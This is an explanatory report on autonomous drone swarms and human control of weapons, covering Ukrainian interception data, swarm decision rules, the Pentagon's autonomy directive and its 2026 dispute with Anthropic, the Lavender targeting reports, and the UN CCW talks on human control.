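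A drone that flies twice as fast leaves half as much time to check what it is and intercept it. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shahed-type drones but 66 percent of the faster jet-powered ones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*. In the week of 22–28 November it destroyed 77 percent of jet-powered Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

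The official figures cannot show whether interceptors caused this improvement, because they combine interceptors with fighters, missiles, guns and electronic warfare. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* considers it highly likely that they did. The figures also cannot show how well interceptors work, or whether those that need a person's approval do worse than those that don't.

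### How a swarm combines its readings

Several drones observing the same object may classify it differently. Oktenli argues in an essay that the rule for combining their readings into one action largely determines who can be held accountable for the result. He describes three patterns. In the first, a small group engages only when every drone's own threshold is met. In the second, a large, distributed operation can succeed when enough drones reach their targets. In the third, one drone leads and the others follow.

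An example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that five drones inspect a vehicle. Each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, and a 90 percent chance of recognising a real launcher. These rates are invented, since Oktenli gives none. If the drones err independently, the chance that all five mistake the lorry is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If any three are enough, the chance is

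10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Oktenli's distributed pattern does not require a vote, so the table also includes a rule under which any drone may attack on its own reading. The third column assumes that half of each drone's mistakes have a cause that fools all five together, such as an unusual load on the lorry.

| Rule | Lorry attacked, independent errors | Lorry attacked, half the errors shared | Real launcher attacked, independent errors |
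|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 5% | 59% |
| Any three must agree | 0.9% | 5% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Any one drone may attack | 41% | 28% | over 99.9% |

Shared errors remove most of the benefit of having drones vote before an attack. If errors are independent, requiring three of five drones to agree looks like an excellent compromise. A swarm that inspected 200 civilian lorries would attack about two of them, compared with 20 if a leader decided and 82 if any drone could act alone. If errors are shared, however, even requiring all five to agree leads to 5,000 times as many wrong attacks as the independent calculation predicts. Drones with the same cameras and software are likely to share many errors, so a commander who hears that five drones agree may have little more evidence than one drone would give.

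Oktenli thinks responsibility is easiest to trace when every member of a team must confirm the target, because each confirmation is explicit and recorded. He is referring to the small Ukrainian teams of the early war, in which people gave the confirmations. If five copies of a program confirm instead, the record contains five readings but no human decision about that particular target. Responsibility then falls on whoever approved the program and its threshold, and on the commander who sent the drones there.

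In a large distributed operation, Oktenli finds that responsibility spreads across the group, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. If one drone leads the others, it is easier to find the person who set the leader's limits. But every follower repeats the leader's mistake, and that person may not have understood what the followers would do. The Straits Times describes a related weakness in Russia's V2U drones, which have wings of different colours to show their order of attack. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn, and those behind it may follow.

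Oktenli wants lawyers to examine the rule before a swarm enters service and to be able to identify where a human makes a judgment in each mode. He also wants detailed records, like those The Space Review's essay recommends for Golden Dome, but warns that they can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if an enemy has slowly corrupted the sensor inputs.

He argues that designers fix the rule before any fight, so a commander cannot later point to a human decision that the design never required. But the design could require commanders to set the threshold, the number of drones that must agree, before each mission. They would then have to decide how many wrong attacks to risk in order to miss fewer launchers. They could require all five drones to agree near a town but only three in an empty field. To choose sensibly, they would need test data on how often the drones make the same mistake together.

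### Demonstrations in China and the United States

Chinese and American demonstrations involve larger numbers or newer methods of control, but less information is available about what the operator did. In January 2026 the Chinese military broadcast footage of one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles, according to DroneXL, a trade news site. The test came from China's National University of Defence Technology. The site calls the footage "a capability signal", but the figure of 200 comes from the Chinese military's own presentation. DroneXL's report does not specify whether the soldier chose targets, started a pre-programmed flight or could stop individual drones.

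In the same month, the Pentagon released a video from a programme called Swarm Forge. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), the longer text of the article in The Straits Times, describes several FPV drones hitting targets in quick succession. The drones used software from Auterion, an American company that has supplied tens of thousands of drone kits to Ukraine. The operator selects a target, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its task. This resembles Fink's account of Swarmer. The article suggests, but does not confirm, that Ukraine may already be using the capability.

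DroneXL also reports that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon contest to develop swarms that people control by voice. The contest suggests that the Pentagon wants such swarms, but does not establish that anyone can build them. Speaking may be quicker than tapping a screen, but spoken orders are often vague. If an operator says "attack the vehicles by the bridge", the software has to determine which vehicles the operator means, and so makes part of the choice of target.

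The table compares these claims with the 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell.

| System | Machines | Setting | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8–10 | Combat | The company; a Ukrainian officer for groups of up to 8 |
| Swarmer | 25 | Tests | The company |
| Swarm Forge | Several | Live-fire video | The Pentagon |
| OFFSET | 174 | Unarmed exercise | Its developers, in a published paper |
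| Chinese test | 200 | Broadcast demonstration | The Chinese military |

The larger numbers do not come from combat and have not been independently confirmed, so they don't show how many drones one person can control in a war. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front in March 2026, but it says only that swarms may have been used. The strikes would have looked much the same from the ground if each drone had its own pilot.

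Limited radio capacity is one reason combat groups remain small. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone sends updates to every other, 3 drones need 6 one-way exchanges, 25 need 600, and 200 need 39,800. Designers can reduce this traffic by having drones communicate only with their neighbours, but then no drone, and perhaps no operator, has a current picture of the whole group.

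### The case for more autonomy

Ukraine's main argument for autonomy is that it has too few soldiers and that flying drones is dangerous for their operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon. It also reports that Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, has said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". Lebedenko told AFP that the main purpose of swarms is to save soldiers' lives.

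Protecting operators and reducing the number needed are separate problems. Fedorov's near-term goal is for operators to control drones from elsewhere in the country. This would let them leave the front without giving up any decisions, but Ukraine would still need as many of them. Swarms could reduce that number, and jamming strengthens the case for swarms because remote control depends on a communications link. But Ukraine could also manage with many fewer operators by automating take-off, navigation and the return flight, while a person still selects each target.

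Some developers want more autonomy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped" and that his company was working on "massively scalable full autonomy" instead. His scepticism is about the usefulness of coordination. Concerns about human control would still apply to a thousand drones that each selected their own targets, even if they never communicated.

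Fink told AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology to decide "what's a valid target", and that his company, Swarmer, wants humans to make that decision. Two days earlier, he had told investors that Swarmer had demonstrated an "autonomous seek-and-hit operation" in Japan. He did not say who chose the target. If the drones did, Swarmer has built a capability that Fink says nobody can trust yet, and customers rather than engineers will decide whether to use it.

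Critics reply that keeping a person in the loop may achieve little if software supplies more targets than people can examine. The Cipher Brief's article gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the article raises the question of when tired analysts start to "rubber-stamp" them. Richard Moyes of Article 36, whom Oktenli cites, says human decision-making stops being meaningful if people don't know where the information came from or how current it is.

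Checking 12,000 targets a week at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours, which three people could do. If each check takes ten minutes, because someone has to look for civilians nearby and weigh the likely harm, the work would take 2,000 hours and 50 people. Ukraine could probably find 50 analysts, who could work far from the front. It would be much harder to have enough of them free when a large assault produces hundreds of targets at once.

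The Cipher Brief's article proposes limiting how many urgent alerts one person receives, and treating approval rates close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. But analysts will also approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. Commanders could test whether analysts catch errors by occasionally inserting known false targets into the list during exercises and counting how many the analysts approve.

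## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

The US military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve every engagement, though many people believe it does. In 2026, the absence of that requirement became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

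### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This requirement has hardly changed since 2012, and the current text does not use the phrase "in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into an area in the morning may therefore have exercised judgment over whatever it attacks there in the afternoon.

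The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the Pentagon for leaving it undefined again when it revised the text in 2023. Some vagueness may be justified, because a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different amounts of supervision. But the directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator, so an officer in charge of a thousand drones has no numerical standard for judging whether they are adequately supervised.

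An official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Because the directive is a policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

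### Senior review and testing

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before entry into service.

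They must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request further instructions from an operator. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they must see evidence that trained operators can understand its display and switch its functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended.

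Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and target only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

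In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the general duties to test the weapon and leave room for human judgment. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

Weapons that are exempt from senior review still need testing. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. They must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to swarms, and engineers must retest after changing the software. The directive leaves minimum reliability thresholds to other officials. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

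The required level of confidence matters more as the number of weapons grows. If engineers run 300 independent mock attacks without hitting a wrong target, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below 1 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, a swarm that makes a thousand attacks would hit about ten wrong targets. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 mock attacks without an error. Even that result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

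### Three cases

If an operator marks 12 missile launchers on a map and sends 30 drones that coordinate which launcher each one attacks and when, the swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator chose the targets. The directive allows such a weapon to rank the chosen targets, time the shots and steer itself to them. It needs senior review only if it also has a mode for finding targets by itself.

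However, the list may have far more than 12 targets, and software may have drawn it up. An officer who accepted 200 suggested targets in a few minutes would arguably still have selected them, because the directive does not specify how closely an operator must examine each one. Software that only suggests targets may also fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons.

A commander might instead order the swarm to attack any tank of a certain model inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours. A model of tank is too broad to count as a selected group, so the swarm now counts as an autonomous weapon and senior officials must review it. They approve the weapon and its intended uses rather than this mission, and after that nobody has to approve each tank. The commander authorises the attacks in advance by choosing the model, square and hours, and must do so with "appropriate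 care" and in accordance with the law of war.

This swarm would need a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differed substantially from what the officials had approved. Weekly software updates that might each change little could produce a very different weapon over a year. The directive doesn't specify how much change is substantial, so someone in the programme has to notice when the small changes have added up to a substantial one.

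The third case is an automatic gun that defends a base against drones while a soldier watches, ready to stop it. It is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and it is exempt from senior review. A gun meant to fire at soldiers climbing the fence would not be exempt, because the exemption covers only weapons that target equipment. Aircraft count as equipment, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt too, although Patriots killed three airmen in 2003. Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors could hardly count as local defence, so if they chose their own targets they would need senior review, in addition to the human decision that the 1987 law requires.

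Ordinary reviews of counter-drone weapons are also getting faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that calls for lawyers to finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Whether a weapon gets a new review will therefore depend partly on what officials regard as the same use, and a gun that is safe at a desert outpost may not be safe beside a town. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable after the drone attack that killed six soldiers in Kuwait.

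### A policy under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

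Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He worried that enemies might cause such incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded hastily, and that the United States might then lose access to foreign bases.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new doctrine's prediction of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

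In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement may well describe how the department uses its newer AI tools, but the directive does not require that practice. The statement also cannot describe every American weapon, because automatic ship guns have selected their own targets for decades.

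### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy under which AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed them on 26 February as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. (The Pentagon now also calls itself the Department of War.)

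Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he considered today's best AI models too unreliable to power the fully autonomous kind, and wrote that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

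Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The directive's category of autonomous weapons is wider because it also includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's exception would have covered a base-defence gun with a soldier watching it.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both exceptions, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He found these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The Pentagon offered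 new contract language, but Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions (Fortune, 2026).

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. By his account, neither side planned at the time to put Claude in charge of a fully autonomous weapon, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid it. No general American law bans such weapons, and the directive permits them after review, so allowing all lawful uses would leave the decision to the Pentagon.

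The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, and that a company's restrictions could hinder an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere in particular operations, and that a supplier should not knowingly sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. The directive's testing rules ought to keep an unreliable model out of weapons. But the Pentagon decides how reliable a model must be, while a contractual ban would apply whatever its officials concluded.

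### OpenAI's agreement and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and soon published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive does not require a person to control each engagement, so this restriction is narrower than it may seem.

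OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a swarm that stays connected.

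Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck one down. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and wanted to "make a public example" of it, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

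On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers, ABC News reports.

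The appeals ruling supports the Pentagon's restrictions on its own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The judges delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review it. Lin's ruling against the wider bans remained in force. These cases concerned the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, so they did not settle whether current AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

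### Soldiers who can refuse

Amodei's other concern would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. In an interview early in 2026, he said that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on people who would, "we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons remove that safeguard. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that one person or a handful might operate an entire drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

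A single drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, so 100 strikes with separate crews would involve at least 300. One commander with a swarm might order all 100 strikes. If each person had a 5 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 5 percent with one person, 40 percent with ten and over 99 percent with a hundred.

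If one of a hundred pilots refused, 99 drones would still fly. A refusal protects people mainly if other pilots follow the example, or if it delays the attack and alerts someone who can stop it. Soldiers' decisions are also not independent, because soldiers have the same training and may have heard the same false story about who is in the target area. Soldiers have often obeyed criminal orders, so the check that Amodei wants to preserve is real but unreliable.

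Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Anthropic's concerns by saying that at some level people have to trust the military to do the right thing. The June memorandum similarly bases trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible for an attack, but it does not address Amodei's point, because an unbroken chain of command can still have only one person at the end of it who could refuse.

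His argument also applies to weapons that Anthropic was willing to support. If one operator approves every target for 1,000 drones, the swarm is semi-autonomous and has a human in the loop, but only one operator can refuse. Keeping more people in a position to refuse would require a rule about numbers, such as requiring two or more officers to authorise a large attack. The staff who launch and maintain the drones could also refuse, but they might not know the targets.

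### What a five-second minimum would change

Investigators could use the system's records to check compliance with ARI's proposed five-second minimum for lethal engagements. That would be much easier than deciding whether human judgment was "appropriate". The delay would also give an operator some chance to stop an obvious mistake.

The minimum would limit an operator's workload only if the delays could not overlap, so Congress could instead require five seconds of one person's undivided attention for each target. One person supervising the 100 drones that find ten candidates a minute would then spend 50 seconds of every minute, or 83 percent of the time, on approvals. In the Tomahawk experiments, performance began to fall at 70 percent. To stay under that level, the unit would need a second person, and a swarm of 1,000 drones would need twelve people.

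A single minimum review time doesn't suit very different kinds of attack. Five seconds could be too long for a ship under missile attack, which is why ARI exempts time-critical defences. It is far too short for a strike on a house that will still be there in an hour, where the attacker would usually lose little by waiting longer. Officers might also treat the legal minimum as the normal length of a review.

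### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

The best-known reports of hurried approvals concern Lavender, an Israeli system that used data about people in Gaza to identify suspected militants. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the officers, the main check before a strike was whether the target was a man, although a sample had shown that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

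The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot establish how typical their experience was. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a military can require careful examination while officers under pressure check targets much more quickly. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would help settle the matter.

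If the officers' account is accurate, each target received 20 seconds of review, four times ARI's minimum. At that rate, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Lavender was not a weapon, and people approved its suggestions before other people carried out the strikes, so humans were formally in the loop throughout.

The check the officers described could catch only women listed by mistake. At Lavender's reported error rate, 100 of 1,000 names would be wrong. If 90 of those 100 were men (an invented figure), the check would remove ten names and leave 90 mistakes among 990, or about 9 percent. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not catch any more. An officer with a separate source showing that a suspect's phone now belonged to a relative might correct a mistake within 20 seconds.

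More time therefore helps only when the person can use it to learn something that could change the decision. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner had a minute or more and still made the wrong decision. The reviewer also needs real freedom to reject a target. If a commander expects a certain number of approvals by evening, an officer who takes longer over doubtful names will fall behind. A law could require officers to record what evidence they checked besides the software's recommendation, and could prohibit an attack if they checked none.

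## The United Nations talks on human control, 2013–2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its member states, now 128, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and much of the argument has been about what human control means. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on elements for a possible set of rules. On 21 November the member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

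### What Article 36 proposed

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into these talks from Article 36, whose 2013 paper on British policy set three requirements. Horowitz and Scharre summarise them:

- Information: the operator and planners must know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reasons for suggesting each object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
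- Action: a person must start the attack with a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about what it adds to existing law. Some see it as a principle that helps people design and use weapons lawfully. Others want a new legal standard, under which a weapon that met every existing rule would still be illegal if people had too little control over it. Horowitz and Scharre don't choose between these views, but they think any useful definition has to address the worries behind the phrase: that nobody will be accountable when a weapon strikes the wrong target, that people will leave moral judgments to machines, and that one failure could send a weapon against many wrong targets.

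Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed the phrase "meaningful human control" at their first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. They later set up a formal expert group, which started work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts. The group's later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

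### One order for 200 munitions

An example shows how the main accounts of human control differ. A commander releases 200 munitions over a square of farmland ten kilometres across, with orders to destroy any armoured vehicle they find there in the next two hours. Reconnaissance half an hour earlier found about 100 enemy armoured vehicles, mostly in open fields. The square also contains roads, farms and a few villages. Nobody can recall the munitions after launch. They are autonomous weapons because they then choose their own targets, and the commander's order is an advance authorisation.

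The release meets Article 36's requirements for a positive act and for a commander who can answer for it, but not its requirement for adequate information. The commander knows why armoured vehicles in general are targets, but nobody can yet give a reason for attacking any particular vehicle, because no munition has found one.

Horowitz and Scharre require an informed decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon operated by trained people. The commander could meet these conditions if the villages are far from the vehicles and tests have shown how often the munitions mistake farm machinery for armour. The conditions do not require the commander to be able to recall the munitions. The same order would not meet them if the reconnaissance were old or the munitions untested.

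The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two different conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires the people and machines together to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use the weapon, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use to understand both what the weapon can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

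Suppose the crew of a damaged tank climb out and surrender an hour after launch, giving the commander a strong reason to spare them. If a munition's sensor registers only the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle, it will attack anyway, so it fails the tracking condition even though it worked as designed. Tracing can fail because knowledge is split between people. A commander who knows it is harvest time may not know that the sensor confuses combine harvesters with tanks, and the engineers who know of this flaw may not know where the munitions will fly.

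These conditions don't always favour having a person approve each strike. An operator who approves 200 strikes at six seconds each can respond to very few reasons, and a munition that reliably recognised surrender might do better. Soldiers also miss things that ought to change their decisions, but the tracking condition doesn't specify how many misses are too many.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, argues that the debate focuses too much on the moment of attack. Before an attack, commanders set objectives, staff study possible targets, and planners match weapons to them. Afterwards, analysts assess the results. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates chosen by others has little control at that moment, but the military may still have controlled the attack closely. Horowitz and Scharre similarly describe pilots who carry out strikes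 that lawyers, staff and commanders have already examined.

On Ekelhof's view, staff could exercise a lot of control over the 200 munitions. They can map the villages, estimate civilian harm, shrink the square and shorten the two hours. But they are studying a type of object and guessing where examples of it will be, whereas staff who plan an attack on a bridge know which bridge the bomb will hit. Their work therefore controls the attack only as long as the guess is right. Sharing the work among many people also makes it easier for each of them to assume that somebody else checked for civilians.

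The release could probably be acceptable under the accounts of Horowitz and Scharre, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Ekelhof if it took place in an empty desert, with fresh reconnaissance and well-tested munitions. Near a village, the three accounts would lead to different conclusions, and the law of armed conflict also becomes hard to apply.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on people who plan or order attacks. They must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and attack only the latter. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if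 it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these duties in detail. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but the basic principles also bind states through customary international law.

Distinction depends on what is in the square as well as on the munitions. Suppose the munitions recognise 90 percent of armoured vehicles and mistake 1 percent of other vehicles for armour (both rates are invented). If the square holds 100 armoured vehicles and 400 tractors, lorries and buses, the munitions attack 90 armoured vehicles and 4 civilian ones. If the enemy has withdrawn all but five of its vehicles before the munitions arrive, they attack four or five armoured vehicles and still 4 civilian ones. Almost half the strikes are then mistakes, although the munitions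 and the order are the same.

A time limit reduces this danger. By the end of the two hours, the commander's picture of the square is two and a half hours old. The commander also needs to define the target type carefully, because some armoured vehicles are ambulances, which the law protects.

According to Kayser and Pletsch, a user judging such an attack must understand what will trigger the weapon, just as a driver must know what the pedals do but need not understand the engine. The user must also know which people and objects in the area could trigger it, and be able to limit where, when and against what it operates. The commander of the 200 munitions can set these limits but may not know enough about the traffic on the roads.

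### Proportionality over many strikes

Proportionality is harder to judge because one decision covers strikes with very different consequences. Suppose the commander's staff expect the munitions to destroy 100 vehicles. Ninety-five are in open fields, where they expect no civilian deaths, and five are beside houses, where they expect eight per strike. They expect 40 civilian deaths from the whole release, or 0.4 per vehicle, which a commander facing a large armoured offensive might accept.

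Somebody who judged each strike separately could refuse the five beside the houses, which would leave 5 percent of the vehicles unhit and avoid all 40 expected deaths. The commander could get the same result with one order forbidding strikes near houses, provided that the munitions can carry it out and the map shows every house.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the release is one attack or 200. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that it would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its isolated parts. This makes sense for a coordinated operation, since destroying one tank may matter only if the rest are destroyed too. But the protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town or village as a single target. The 200 munitions would aim at the vehicles separately, but the commander would have judged all the vehicles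 together. The rule was written for older kinds of bombardment, and how it applies here is open to argument.

The military advantage also changes during the attack. Suppose the enemy can no longer advance after losing 60 vehicles. The first 60 strikes stop the offensive, and the next 40 gain much less, even though each may endanger civilians just as much. A person approving strikes one at a time could stop after the sixtieth, whereas a commander who approved all 100 beforehand made a single estimate of what they would achieve together.

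The duty to call off an attack is also a problem because nobody can recall these munitions. The law does not require every weapon to be recallable. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, for example, but it usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the situation to change. The case that a working radio link is a feasible precaution is much stronger for munitions that search for two hours.

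Coordination makes the estimate even harder. A swarm's behaviour emerges from how its members interact, so knowing how one drone behaves is not enough to predict what the group will do. Military technology researcher Maaike Verbruggen examined this subject in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), a paper for a European network of disarmament researchers.

In the farmland example, 200 strikes over 100 square kilometres would average two per square kilometre. If the munitions share what they find, one that spots a column of tanks in a village might attract 50 others. An estimate of civilian harm based on the average would then be badly wrong for that village. The commander could limit the number of strikes in any one place, which would be unnecessary if each munition had its own operator.

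### The limits in the expert group's text

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the rolling text in 2024, and delegations revised it until September 2026. An earlier report by the group, from 2023, had already concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts. LAWS, the CCW's own abbreviation, stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

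The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), went further by requiring states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. States would do this partly by limiting the scale of the operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that the weapon could undertake by itself.

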